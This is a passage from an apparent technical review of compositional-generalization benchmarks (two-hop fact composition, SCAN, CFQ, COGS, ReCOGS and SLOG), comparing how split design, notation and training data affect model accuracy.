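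A person who knows how to combine facts can use a new one as soon as they hear it. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, tested whether a grokked model can do the same. They trained transformers with shared layers on a world with the same size and 95 to 5 division as Wang and colleagues'. After about a million steps, the model could reliably answer questions from isolated facts.

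The researchers then trained the model further on 2,000 new facts about the familiar entities. To prevent forgetting, they included 8,000 of the old combined facts and the two-hop questions that could be built from them. The model could use a new fact as the first hop almost at once. When the new fact was the second hop, the model found the right bridge entity but failed to give the answer. It learned to answer these questions only after another long period of training or many more examples that combined the new facts.

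This is evidence against the stronger version of the storage objection, that a model with shared layers can apply its rule to any fact it has stored. The model had stored the facts and its layers were shared, yet the second step failed. A mismatch like the one in Fu and colleagues' looped model could produce the same pattern, so a small correction might be enough to make the second step work. But as trained, the model's procedure did not generalize beyond its original facts.

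He and colleagues also found a model that passed the original test without using the two-step method. They had added training questions that paired a combined fact in the first position with an isolated fact in the second. Long after fitting its training set, the model reached high accuracy on questions built from two isolated facts, so it appeared to have grokked. However, the correct bridge did not appear in its middle layers. When the researchers taught it new facts, it memorized them but could not combine them with old ones.

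The new facts could distinguish this model from one that finds the bridge, which the original test could not do. Adding facts after training is therefore a useful extra test whenever the claim is that a model can combine any facts it has learned. The new facts should be tested in each position separately, because success in the first position is little evidence of success in the second.

### Entities and events that are absent from training

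Knowledge-graph completion is the task of finding missing facts in a large collection or judging whether a proposed fact is true. Tests of this task are often inductive, meaning they include entities that appear in no training fact. In *RADAR*, Xue, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on WN18RR, a collection of relations between English words. They removed up to 40 percent of the entities, along with every training fact that mentioned them, and asked models to judge proposed facts.

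One study compared two ways of training the same language model. The first trained it on facts written out as text, and the second trained it to choose the correct entity from a list of candidates. With 40 percent of entities removed, the first method did much worse on test facts involving a removed entity, while the second was considerably more stable.

This test is fair because the model receives each entity's name as text and had seen many of these words in its earlier training on general text, so the name supplies properties that the training collection doesn't. The entities are therefore unseen only in this collection, and a good score may partly reflect what the model already knew. The difference between the two methods' scores is easier to interpret than either score alone, because both methods started from the same model.

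The label "unseen" also covers both facts with one new entity and facts with two, since Xue and colleagues applied it to any test fact with at least one removed entity. If all entities were equally common, removing 40 percent would affect 1 − 0.6² = 64 percent of test facts, and three quarters of those would have only one new entity. Scoring the facts with two new entities separately would show how much the model relies on the familiar entity in the others.

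A model has no earlier knowledge of invented events. In *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write documents about 100 fictional events, in styles such as news articles and blog posts. Their document split holds out some documents about every event, so a model trained on the rest can still learn about each event. Their event split holds out all the documents about a third of the events.

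The researchers trained several language models on a mixture of these documents and ordinary web text. The models improved less under the event split than under the document split, both at predicting the held-out documents and at answering questions about the events. But under the event split, accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose almost as much for events absent from training as for events included in it. This happened even though the researchers had kept only questions that a strong language model could not answer without the relevant document.

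The models can't have learned the facts of an invented event from documents they never saw. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suspect that the documents overlap more than intended, and that the models partly learned what the fictional material is like in general. If the researchers had asked only about events in training, the whole improvement would have looked like new factual knowledge. Events absent from training can't test whether a model recalls facts, but they make a good control, because only the extra improvement on events that were in training is evidence that the model learned facts about them.

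## Holding out combinations in SCAN and CFQ

Researchers can hold out combinations of words in a command language, much as the two-hop experiments held out combinations of facts, and they can split the same language in several ways. The best-known example is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni used to train networks to translate written commands into sequences of actions. The same network design scored above 98 percent on some SCAN splits and below 3 percent on others.

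### The SCAN language

SCAN has four verbs with actions of their own (walk, look, run and jump) and "turn", which only changes direction. "Opposite" means turning twice before acting, and "around" means turning four times and acting after each turn. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat the phrase before them. "And" joins two phrases, and "after" joins them in reverse order. For example:

- "turn left twice" gives LTURN LTURN.
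- "jump around right" gives RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP.
- "run after walk opposite left" gives LTURN LTURN WALK RUN.

SCAN's grammar has 34 basic phrases, such as "jump around right". Each can stand alone or be followed by "twice" or "thrice", which gives 102 phrases. A command is either one of these or two of them joined by "and" or "after", so there are 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands.

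This structure suggests an alternative to the intended procedure. A phrase joiner would store the answer to every phrase in its training set, treating "jump", "jump twice" and "jump thrice" as three separate phrases. It could join two stored answers, but it couldn't work out the answer to a new phrase. Its score on any split can be calculated from the grammar.

### Six splits and one network

Lake and Baroni compared 180 network configurations. The best overall was an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the command one word at a time and then outputs the actions one at a time. *Rearranging the Familiar* (Loula, Baroni and Lake, 2018) tested the same design on further splits. The table shows the network's average exact-match accuracy over five runs.

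| What the test set holds out | Test commands | Network | Phrase joiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the commands | 4,182 | 99.7% | 100% |
| Longer commands with "turn left" | 1,208 | 90.0% | 33% |
| Longer commands with "jump" | 7,706 | 0.08% | 4% |
| "Jump around right" | 1,173 | 98.4% | 0% |
| Every verb with "around right" | 4,476 | 2.5% | 0% |
| Answers of 24 or more actions | 3,920 | 13.8% | 20% |

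A researcher who ran only the first, second and fourth of these tests would probably conclude that the network can recombine familiar parts, but the other three would suggest that it can't.

In the **random** split, the training set contains each of the 102 phrases hundreds of times, so the phrase joiner passes. With only 2 percent of all commands in training, each phrase still occurred about eight times on average, and the network scored 54 percent. With 4 percent, it scored 93 percent.

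In the "turn left" split, the training set contains "turn left" by itself and every command without that phrase. Lake and Baroni repeated the isolated command until it made up about a tenth of the training presentations. In the median run, the network made 45 errors, all on commands that joined another phrase to "turn left" or "turn left thrice". It executed "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". The network therefore scored 96 percent in this run without using the intended procedure.

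The "jump" split has the same design, with a training set of "jump" by itself and about 13,200 commands that don't contain it. In the median run, the network got two of the 7,706 test commands right. It did worse than the phrase joiner, which can at least join "jump" to other phrases.

**"Around right".** Loula and colleagues first removed all commands with "turn around right", because "turn" behaves differently from the other verbs. When they held out only "jump around right", training still contained "around right" with the other three verbs, and the network could apply the phrase to "jump". Training on it with a single other verb was enough for nearly perfect accuracy. When they held out "around right" with every verb, the network could not build the phrase from "around" and "right", even though training still contained "around left" and many other uses of "right".

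The swap learner described earlier would pass both tests, because "left" and "right" appear in the same positions in training. The network evidently treated verbs as interchangeable but not directions. It scored just 23.5 percent even when the held-out phrases were as short as "run right" and training included "run around right", so length was not the only obstacle.

SCAN's length split puts all 16,990 commands with answers of up to 22 actions in the training set and the 3,920 with longer answers in the test set. "Jump around left thrice" takes 24 actions, so no training command applies both "around" and "thrice" to a verb other than "turn". Such phrases appear in 3,144 of the test commands. The length split is therefore also largely a compositional split, and a low score on it can't be attributed to length alone.

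The phrase joiner can answer the other 776 commands. It would score 98 percent on answers with 24 actions, 57 percent on those with 25 and zero on those with 26, and it would succeed only on commands of eight or nine words. Lake and Baroni's network had the same sharp drop between 25 and 26 actions and the same limit on command length, which suggests that the network was mostly joining phrases it knew.

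Another network in the same study did better, scoring 20.8 percent unaided and 60.2 percent when the researchers forced it to stop at the right length. With this help, it got 22.8 percent of the 48-action commands right. Each of those commands consists of two phrases that never occur in training.

### Why "turn left" is easier than "jump"

The "turn left" and "jump" splits both show a command by itself in training and then test it in combination, but they differ in how often the command's action appears in the training answers. In the "turn left" split, the action LTURN occurs in the answers to "walk left", "jump opposite left" and thousands of other commands, so the network is trained to produce it in many contexts even though it sees the words "turn left" only by themselves. In the "jump" split, the action JUMP occurs in only one training answer.

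Lake and Baroni found a matching difference inside the network. They compared the directions of its internal states after it read different commands, with 1 again meaning the same direction. The state for "run" was close to those for "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65). The state for "jump" was closest to that for "run", at only 0.15.

The "jump" test may therefore measure whether a network recognizes a new word as a verb more than whether it can combine words. The only evidence in the training set that "jump" is a verb is that the other one-word commands are "walk", "look" and "run". Three examples are weak evidence, though *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) goes slightly too far in saying there is none. In that paper's experiments, one recurrent network scored 12.5 percent on the original "jump" split. Adding a single longer command with "jump" to training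 raised this to 58 percent, and adding 32 raised it to 99.6 percent.

Bastings and colleagues also question what a good score on SCAN shows, because a network can translate the commands almost word by word, without keeping track of what it has already written. When they removed the connection that feeds each output back into the network, its score on the "turn left" split rose from 59 to 91 percent. When they reversed the task, so that the network had to translate actions into commands, it scored 51 percent on a random split without the connection and 99.8 percent with it. A good score on "turn left" is therefore compatible with a simple translation strategy that fails on a closely related task.

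*Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) describes the networks' behaviour on SCAN as fuzzy generalization based on similarity. This description fits the contrast between "turn left" and "jump" well. But the networks learn which items are similar from the training set, so a different training set might produce a different result.

### More verbs in the training set

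Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks of the time could not extract systematic rules from their training data. Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, tested whether the training data was the problem. They added new verbs to the language, such as "swim" and "clap", which followed the same grammar as "walk". "Jump" still occurred only by itself, the test set was unchanged, and the training set was no larger.

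Accuracy on "jump" rose with the number of verbs until ordinary LSTMs and transformers were nearly perfect. With enough verbs, a transformer did well after training on only 2,000 examples, less than a fifth of the original number. As the number of verbs grew, the network's learned vector for "jump" also moved closer to those of the other verbs.

The new verbs helped only if they appeared in enough longer training commands. When most of them occurred in just one longer command each, the models generalized poorly. Larger models tended to do worse on "jump", although models of every size were nearly perfect on the random split.

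Patel and colleagues separated learning the rule from connecting a new word to it. They trained a transformer first on 50 verbs and then on the original SCAN training set. The model did very poorly on "jump" when the second stage updated every weight, but was nearly perfect when that stage updated only the layers that convert words to and from vectors. The rule from the first stage did apply to "jump", as long as further training left the rule intact and only fitted a vector for the new word.

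These results refute the claim that ordinary networks can't learn to use a new verb from one example. The original result still holds for the networks that Lake and Baroni trained, which gave wrong answers to almost every new command with "jump". A score on a held-out split is evidence about a trained model, so researchers also need to vary the training set, as Patel and colleagues did, to draw a conclusion about an architecture.

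A weaker version of the original conclusion still holds. Patel and colleagues accept that ordinary networks have a weaker built-in tendency to generalize this way than architectures designed for the purpose, and they cite experiments in which people managed similar tasks. The success they report is also specific to verbs. Dozens of interchangeable verbs in the training data are good evidence that the next verb works the same way, but the data still contain only two directions.

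The same explanation may apply to whole structures. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) define type diversity as the number of different grammar rules that build a given type of phrase. "A cat" and "the mice" come from one rule for noun phrases, while "a cat on a mat" comes from another. They generated more than 100 variants of SCAN, along with variants of COGS, a dataset of English sentences and their meanings. Type diversity was as closely related to accuracy on new structures as to accuracy on new uses of words.

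### CFQ and a measure of new combinations

Each SCAN split reflects a researcher's judgment about what makes a combination new. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) replaced these judgments with a measurement. They applied it to SCAN and to their own dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ). CFQ has 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people who make them, and the model has to translate each one into a database query.

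A program generates every question from a set of 443 rules and records which rules it used. The rules are the atoms, and combinations of rules within an example are the compounds. In simplified terms, the atoms of "Who directed Inception?" are the verb "directed", the name "Inception" and the question pattern "Who X Y?", where X stands for any verb and Y for any name. "Who directed Y?" is a compound because it combines the pattern with a particular verb. The aim is a split in which the training and test sets have similar atoms but different compounds.

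To compare the sets, let p_k be the share of item k in the training set and q_k its share in the test set. The Chernoff coefficient measures how much the two distributions overlap:

C_α(P‖Q) = Σ_k p_k^α × q_k^(1−α)

It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no item in common. Keysers and colleagues subtract it from 1 to get a divergence, using a different α for atoms and compounds:

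- Atom divergence: D_A = 1 − C_0.5
- Compound divergence: D_C = 1 − C_0.1

With α = 0.5, the two sets count equally, so atom divergence is low only if the shares are similar. With α = 0.1, the exact share in training matters much less than whether the compound occurs there at all. (Large compounds contain smaller ones, so the full method also gives less weight to compounds that nearly always occur inside the same larger one.)

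For example, take a language with only four commands, each of which is one compound:

| Command | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Walk left | 45% | 5% |
| Jump right | 45% | 5% |
| Walk right | 5% | 45% |
| Jump left | 5% | 45% |

Each verb and each direction occurs in half of the commands in both sets, so the atom divergence is zero. The compound coefficient is

2 × 0.45^0.1 × 0.05^0.9 + 2 × 0.05^0.1 × 0.45^0.9 ≈ 0.125 + 0.722 = 0.847,

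which gives a compound divergence of about 0.15. The proportions are very different, but every command occurs in training. If training had only the first two commands and the test only the last two, the atom divergence would still be zero and the compound divergence would be 1.

An algorithm builds each split by starting with two empty sets and adding one example at a time, choosing examples that keep atom and compound divergence closest to their targets. A maximum compound divergence (MCD) split makes compound divergence as high as possible while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. Keysers and colleagues reached a compound divergence of about 0.70 on CFQ and 0.74 on SCAN.

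### Accuracy falls as compounds diverge

Keysers and colleagues trained three kinds of network on a series of such splits. One was a Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, like the looped models in the two-hop experiments. The table shows average accuracy at the two extremes.

| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, MCD | SCAN, random | SCAN, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
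| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

Between these extremes, accuracy on CFQ fell steadily as compound divergence rose. On SCAN it stayed close to 100 percent up to a divergence of about 0.2 and then fell. The gains from adding more data of the same kind had largely levelled off at around 80,000 training examples for CFQ and 6,000 for SCAN.

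One question the network got wrong was "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?", where M0 and M1 stand for films. The training set had 1,432 questions of this type with two verbs and 909 with two objects, but none with both. The network produced a query that checked whether the director had directed both films and edited M0, but left out the editing of M1. This error is what we would expect from a model that has learned each pattern separately.

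The training and test sets in MCD splits still differ in more than their compounds. On CFQ, the average training answer was 73 to 84 percent as long as the average test answer. Keysers and colleagues found that differences in length accounted for 11 to 22 percent of the variation in accuracy between splits, compared with 81 to 88 percent for compound divergence.

Compound divergence does not fully measure how difficult a split is. Splitting SCAN by answer length gives a compound divergence of only about 0.44, but both kinds of transformer scored zero on that split. The "jump" and "turn left" splits also have atom divergences of 0.08 and 0.07, well above the 0.02 limit, because in each, one atom is much rarer in training than in the test.

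Moisio and colleagues go further and argue that their results on diversity contradict the idea that compound divergence explains difficulty. The formula shows how divergence can rise even as a test gets easier. Suppose researchers add examples with new verbs to a training set until these make up half of it, and leave the test set alone. This halves the share of every old compound, which multiplies the coefficient by 0.5^0.1, or 0.93. A compound divergence of 0.20 would rise to 0.25, even though Patel and colleagues found that adding verbs makes the test easier.

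The two findings are compatible because Keysers and colleagues split a fixed set of examples in different ways, whereas Moisio and colleagues changed the examples themselves. Compound divergence is therefore useful for comparing splits of one dataset, but it is a poor predictor of which of two training sets a model will learn more from.

### Old scores and current models

All the scores in the tables above come from small networks trained from random initial weights between 2017 and 2019. Small networks of this kind can still fail in the same way. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) reports that two-layer transformers scored zero on "jump" under all four training schedules tested.

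Pre-training on ordinary text changed the results for "jump". Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned T5, a family of pre-trained language models, on SCAN and CFQ in *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*. They also tested CGPS, an earlier architecture designed to handle the identity of words separately from their arrangement. Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*. A dash means the study did not report a score.

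| Model | Year | "Turn left" | "Jump" | Length | SCAN, MCD | CFQ, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no pre-training | 2020 | 99.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 17.8% |
| CGPS | 2020 | 99.7% | 98.8% | 20.3% | 2.0% | 7.1% |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 2020 | 87.9% | 98.3% | 2.0% | 9.1% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 2026 | 69.0% | – | 11.9% | – | 81.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 2026 | 70.7% | – | 23.4% | – | 83.9% |

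CGPS nearly solved "jump" but did worse than an ordinary transformer on CFQ, so its success did not carry over to other kinds of new combination. T5 also did well on "jump", where pre-training helped considerably because "jump" is used much like "walk" in ordinary English text. Pre-training helped much less on the MCD splits, and T5 did badly on the length split.

The two sets of 2026 scores for Llama come from different training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict the correct answer one symbol at a time. In Fu and Liu's reinforcement learning, which followed a round of supervised training, the model generates eight answers to each command. Training then makes the answers that score above the average of the eight more likely. In one version, an answer scores 1 if it is exactly right and 0 otherwise. The version in the table gives partial credit for the right actions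 and the right pattern. Neither version was consistently better. The results for Qwen were similar, with 18 to 23 percent on length and 79 to 81 percent on CFQ.

CFQ's MCD splits are therefore no longer as hard as they were in 2019, but SCAN's length split is still hard for fine-tuned models of this size. Reinforcement learning made Llama better at choosing among answers it could already produce, but did little to extend the range of commands it could handle. After supervised training alone, its first answer was right for 11 percent of the length test, and at least one of ten answers was right for 24 percent. After reinforcement learning with partial credit, both figures were about 24 percent.

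That ceiling is not far above the 20 percent that the phrase joiner would score, and accuracy was again highest on the shortest test answers. Reporting accuracy separately for the 776 commands made of familiar phrases and the 3,144 with a new phrase would show whether these models do more than join phrases.

A prompted model had already done far better in 2022, when *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* reported 99.7 percent accuracy on any SCAN split, including the length split, without fine-tuning. The model breaks a command into simpler ones and solves them in order, using earlier answers to build later ones. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example "look around right thrice and walk twice", which becomes "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". The prompt contains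 eight examples of breaking up commands and 14 of translating simple ones.

SCAN has therefore not been a hard problem for a large model with a suitable prompt since 2022. But the prompt demonstrates the decomposition that the splits were designed to make a model discover. The 99.7 percent result is good evidence that a model can apply a demonstrated procedure to long commands. Fu and Liu's models had to find a procedure from pairs of commands and answers. That is a different ability, and they mostly lacked it on the length split.

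## New words and new structures in COGS

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, built a test similar to SCAN from English sentences. The model reads a sentence and writes its logical form, a formula that states who did what to whom. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes:

```
*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)
```

Each x stands for a thing or an event, and its number gives the position of the matching word, counting from zero. So x1 is the hedgehog, x2 is the eating and x4 is the cake. The agent is what does the eating, the theme is what gets eaten, and the asterisk marks "the" rather than "a".

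The training set has 24,155 examples. A separate generalization set has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 kinds of new combination, which fall into two groups:

- **Lexical generalization** (18 kinds) puts a known word into a known structure where it has not appeared before. For example, training contains "hedgehog" only as a subject, and a test sentence is "The baby liked the hedgehog".
- **Structural generalization** (three kinds) requires a new arrangement. In training, phrases such as "on the plate" modify only objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". In one test they modify subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned". The other two tests nest phrases or clauses three to 12 levels deep, after at most two levels in training.

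Kim and Linzen trained a small transformer and two kinds of LSTM from random initial weights, five times each. All three averaged 96 to 99 percent exact match on ordinary held-out sentences. On the generalization set, the transformer averaged 35 percent and the LSTMs 32 and 16 percent, with standard deviations of 6 to 8 points across runs that differed only in random seed. A transformer with about five times as many parameters averaged 20 percent with a standard deviation of 26 points, so a single run of that model provides almost no evidence of how well it generalizes on average.

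### Two findings in one average

Within about a year, other researchers had raised the overall score above 80 percent. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers*, Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues (2022) broke such scores down by kind of test. They compared sequence-to-sequence models, which write the formula one symbol at a time, with parsers that have built-in rules for combining meanings.

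| Model | Examples per new word | Lexical | Deeper clauses | Deeper phrases | Modified subjects | All 21 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Linzen's transformer | 1 | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| Kim and Linzen's transformer | 100 | 77% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| BART, a pre-trained transformer | 100 | 99% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 83% |
| AM parser | 100 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 78% | 98% |
| LeAR parser | 1 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 93% | 99% |

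(The lexical column leaves out two kinds that use people's names as objects, which were harder for most models.)

A model that handles every new word and no new structure would score 18/21, or 86 percent. The rise from 35 percent to the 80s therefore came almost entirely from handling new words better. The best sequence-to-sequence model in the comparison scored 89 percent overall but got none of the modified subjects right.

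Weißenhorn and colleagues also gave BART the correct grammatical tree with each sentence. This solved most of its trouble with names, but it still scored at most 8 percent on each structural test. BART also did badly on new structures when they trained it to output the trees instead of the formulas.

In the AM parser, a neural network predicts a fragment of meaning for each word and a tree that shows which words combine, and fixed rules then assemble the fragments. The network still has to learn that a modifying phrase in COGS always attaches to the noun just before it. The parser scored only 41 percent on more deeply nested phrases until the researchers gave it the distance between words as an extra input.

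But the parser's designers supplied the assembly rules. Wei (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, points out that a programmer could write all of COGS's rules into a compiler, which would get every sentence right without training. A high score is evidence that a system applies the procedure, but not that the system learned it from examples.

### The same meanings in another notation

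A low score can also be misleading, because COGS requires a model to learn a notation as well as how to interpret sentences. In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) changed the notation but kept the meanings the same. Their unmodified transformer already scored 81 percent overall, compared with 35 percent for Kim and Linzen's, probably because they trained for a fixed 300 passes through the data instead of stopping when the error on ordinary sentences levelled off.

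Their simplest change was to write x4 as 4. COGS splits "x4" into three symbols (an x, an underscore and a number), and the first two carry no information. Removing them raised accuracy from 62 to 81 percent on names that appeared only in isolation in training and as objects in the test. In the original formulas, an x follows a comma 44,846 times, while the most common name, Emma, follows one only 4,279 times. A model that has learned this pattern will tend to write an x where a name belongs.

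Position numbers also make the nesting tests harder. Deeper nesting makes sentences longer, so the correct answers contain position numbers that never occur in training. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples end to end and renumbered the positions, which added higher numbers but no deeper nesting. Accuracy on both nesting tests then rose far above the best published results.

The evidence is less clear for modified subjects. In training, modified nouns are always objects and so have fairly high position numbers, whereas in the test they come at the start of the sentence. Moving some modified objects to the front of their training sentences raised the transformer's accuracy from 0 to 19 percent. Adding phrases such as "painting the spaceship" raised it to 83 percent when they shared the label that "on the table" has in the formula, and to 25 percent when they had their own label.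 Wu and colleagues attribute the original failure mostly to the numbering. But the added examples include "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", which has a modified subject, so the rise to 83 percent may come from showing the model the missing structure. The 19 percent result is better evidence about the effect of numbering alone.

The resulting benchmark, ReCOGS, replaces position numbers with random ones and accepts any formula that matches the correct one after consistent renaming and reordering. It was harder than COGS overall because models had also benefited from the link between numbers and positions. On modified subjects, the transformer scored 4.5 percent and the LSTM 13.4 percent. Changes that don't affect meaning can therefore raise or lower scores, so it makes sense to run a split in at least two notations before blaming a failure on interpretation.

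### A solution written by hand

In *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing*, Bruns (2025) tested whether a transformer can represent the right procedure at all by writing a solution in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. The program works on a version of ReCOGS that keeps the position numbers. It compares each sentence with 19 flat patterns, such as noun-verb-noun, and has a few extra rules for modifier phrases and embedded clauses.

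The program scored 100 percent on the ordinary test and on every kind of generalization except modified subjects, where it scored 92 percent. A transformer trained on the same data averaged 20 percent on modified subjects. The transformer's low score therefore doesn't show that the architecture can't do the task, at least for sentences of limited length. The program never builds a tree, so a perfect score on the nesting tests is not evidence that a model represents sentences as trees.

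Bruns needed one special rule, which was to ignore any noun that follows a preposition when looking for the agent or theme of a verb. Without it, the program would take the table to be what burned in "The cake on the table burned". Bruns predicted that the trained transformer would make this kind of error, and it often did.

A program written by hand can't show that training would find the same solution. Bruns argues that the training sentences contain an example of every pattern the program needs, but a model could fit those sentences with other rules. Wei goes further and argues that a plain transformer cannot learn structural generalization in full. The argument has three steps:

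1. Interpreting sentences includes working out whether nested combinations of "and", "or" and "not" are true. This problem is among the hardest in a class called NC¹.
2. Any rule that a transformer can learn from short inputs and apply correctly at every length belongs to a class called TC⁰, according to a 2026 theorem, even if the transformer writes out intermediate steps.
3. Complexity theorists generally assume that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. If so, some sentences will always be beyond what the transformer has learned.

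This argument is about unlimited nesting, and it explains little about the scores on COGS. The logical forms in COGS record only who did what, and producing them doesn't require working out whether anything is true. Kim and Linzen note that a finite-state machine, one of the simplest kinds of computer, could handle the nesting in their sentences. "The cake on the table burned" is also no more deeply nested than "Noah ate the cake on the plate".

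### Is the modified-subject test fair?

The fault may instead lie in the training data. In *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025) call a task fair if the training data unambiguously indicate the intended answer. COGS's training sentences are also compatible with a language in which only objects can have modifying phrases. Real languages have restrictions like this. English, for example, allows "the cat is asleep" but not "the asleep cat".

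They compared this task with an easier one, in which the name "Paula" occurs in training only by itself and the test uses it in sentences. On ReCOGS, their transformer got 92 percent right with Paula as subject. Two changes to the training data ruined this result:

- When the researchers gave "Paula" a dictionary entry that looked like a verb's, accuracy fell to 3 percent. The model had evidently been using the form of the entry to recognize Paula as a name.
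- When they removed every sentence with any name as subject, accuracy fell to 22 percent. The model then had no other names from which to learn that names can be subjects.

The second change makes a lexical test similar to the modified-subject test. Jabbar and colleagues also did the reverse, by adding subjects modified by a "beside" phrase to the training set. "In" and "on" still modified only objects there, but accuracy on modified subjects rose from 4 to 87 percent. This matches the contrast in SCAN between holding out "around right" with one verb and holding it out with every verb.

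These results show convincingly that the model needs some examples of modified subjects, but a test without them could still be fair. A learner would pass if it treated "the cake" and "the cake on the plate" as interchangeable noun phrases, and the training data support doing so because both occur as objects. Even the Paula test is ambiguous, strictly speaking, because a language could have a name that people only use by itself. Fairness is a matter of degree, and the Paula test is fairer because many other names show how a name can be used.

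Human performance might be a better standard. In 2024 Najoung Kim and Paul Smolensky taught adults an invented language in which only objects had adjectives. The participants then produced modified subjects more often than chance. Jabbar and colleagues reply that adults have a lifetime of experience with language, while the networks start with none. Kim and Linzen had already conceded that COGS may be harder than what children face. In a collection of speech to children, they found 13 phrases modifying the subject of a statement and more than 100 modifying objects, whereas the COGS training set has no modified subjects.

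Jabbar and colleagues recommend pre-trained models. These models have probably read many sentences with modified subjects, which makes it harder to know what is new to them. In their experiment, the pre-trained model T5 scored 76 percent on modified subjects. But it had scored zero on the same kind of sentence in COGS's original notation, so ReCOGS's changes to the notation and training data must also have helped.

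A more detailed test comes from Li, Donatelli and colleagues (2023), in *SLOG*, an extension of COGS. They added 100 isolated phrases such as "the cat on the table" to the training set, to show that these are not tied to the object position. In sentences, such phrases still modified only direct objects. The test then put them in other roles:

| Test sentence | Transformer | T5 | LLaMA | AM parser |
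|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fish was given to a cat on the mat | 95.5% | 97.5% | 98.2% | 93.6% |
| Emma gave a fish to a cat on the mat | 22.9% | 50.5% | 75.5% | 100% |
| Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish | 4.5% | 9.7% | 36.3% | 77.9% |
| A cat on a mat ate a fish | 0.0% | 0.8% | 28.9% | 57.6% |

If the models had learned that only direct objects take such phrases, they should have failed on all four rows. Li and colleagues found that the models tended to link a verb to the nearest noun, which makes the mat the eater in the last sentence. The models also tended to attach the phrase to the noun right after the verb, which works in the first row but gives "a fish on the mat" in the second. Both tendencies fit the training sentences.

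Failure on modified subjects is therefore good evidence that a trained model relies on shortcuts instead of a procedure that interprets noun phrases wherever they occur. This holds even if the training data didn't give it a fair chance to learn that procedure. The failure is weak evidence about transformers in general, since the "beside" examples largely removed it. Moisio and colleagues also consider it premature to blame the architecture while most of the evidence comes from COGS and its variants.

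### Seventeen new structures in SLOG

SLOG has 17 kinds of structural generalization, compared with three in COGS, so a model can't get a high overall score through lexical generalization alone. Many of the new tests involve relative clauses and questions. For example, training includes "What did the cat see?" and "Emma said that the cat saw a fish", and the test includes "What did Emma say that the cat found?"

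A transformer trained from scratch scored 27 percent overall, T5 41 percent, LLaMA 40 percent, and the AM parser 71 percent. These results are for 2023 models and are a poor guide to what the largest current models can do.

SLOG also separates depth from length better than COGS does. Its training set includes nesting of up to two levels and of exactly four, and its test set covers three levels and five to 12. The hardest kind of nesting puts one clause in the middle of another, as in "the cat that the horse that the dog liked chased". The transformer trained from scratch scored zero on this structure at three levels, even though it had trained on four. At five or more levels, all three transformers scored zero, even on sentences whose formulas were no longer than those in training. Missing position numbers and unfamiliar lengths can't fully explain these failures. More suitable pre-training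 helps a little. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) reports that two versions of its method beat T5 by 8 and 14 points on the deepest sentences of this type.

The AM parser handled nesting almost perfectly but got every question like "What did Emma say that the cat found?" wrong. The link between "what" and "found" has to cross other links in the sentence, and the version Li and colleagues used does not allow crossing links. Built-in rules can therefore cause a complete failure on structures the designers did not provide for.

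The best SLOG result so far also comes from a parser with built-in rules. The parser in *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) uses grammatical types that specify whether a word combines with something to its left or right. A small trained component assigns one of 26 types to each word, and fixed rules handle the rest of the parsing. With BERT, the pre-trained language model that the AM parser also used, the system averaged 75.9 percent. With DeBERTa-v3-large, a stronger pre-trained model, it averaged 90.7 percent. That version scored 94.5 percent on subjects modified by phrases such as "on the mat", but only 52 percent on subjects modified by relative clauses. Four of the 26 types exist specifically to cover relative clauses and questions, so the high average again partly reflects what the designer supplied.

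*Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) reports that an earlier system, which used rules learned from data to combine words, scored 67.3 percent. That system was trained to reproduce the steps of a conventional parser, so it had much more guidance than a model trained only on sentences and formulas.

The system scored 41.4 percent on questions containing modified nouns. Wei sorted the 1,000 test questions into ten grammatical patterns and found that the system got every question right in six of them and every question wrong in the other four. The 414 correct answers were to questions about the subject, such as "Who cleaned a cake beside a car?", or to passive questions. The 586 wrong answers were all to active questions about an object, such as "What did a mouse award to a girl?" Wei explains this by saying that the training set contains no questions, but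 Li and colleagues' description of the set lists simple questions about objects, such as "What did Emma see?"

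## Checking that held-out combinations are new to the model

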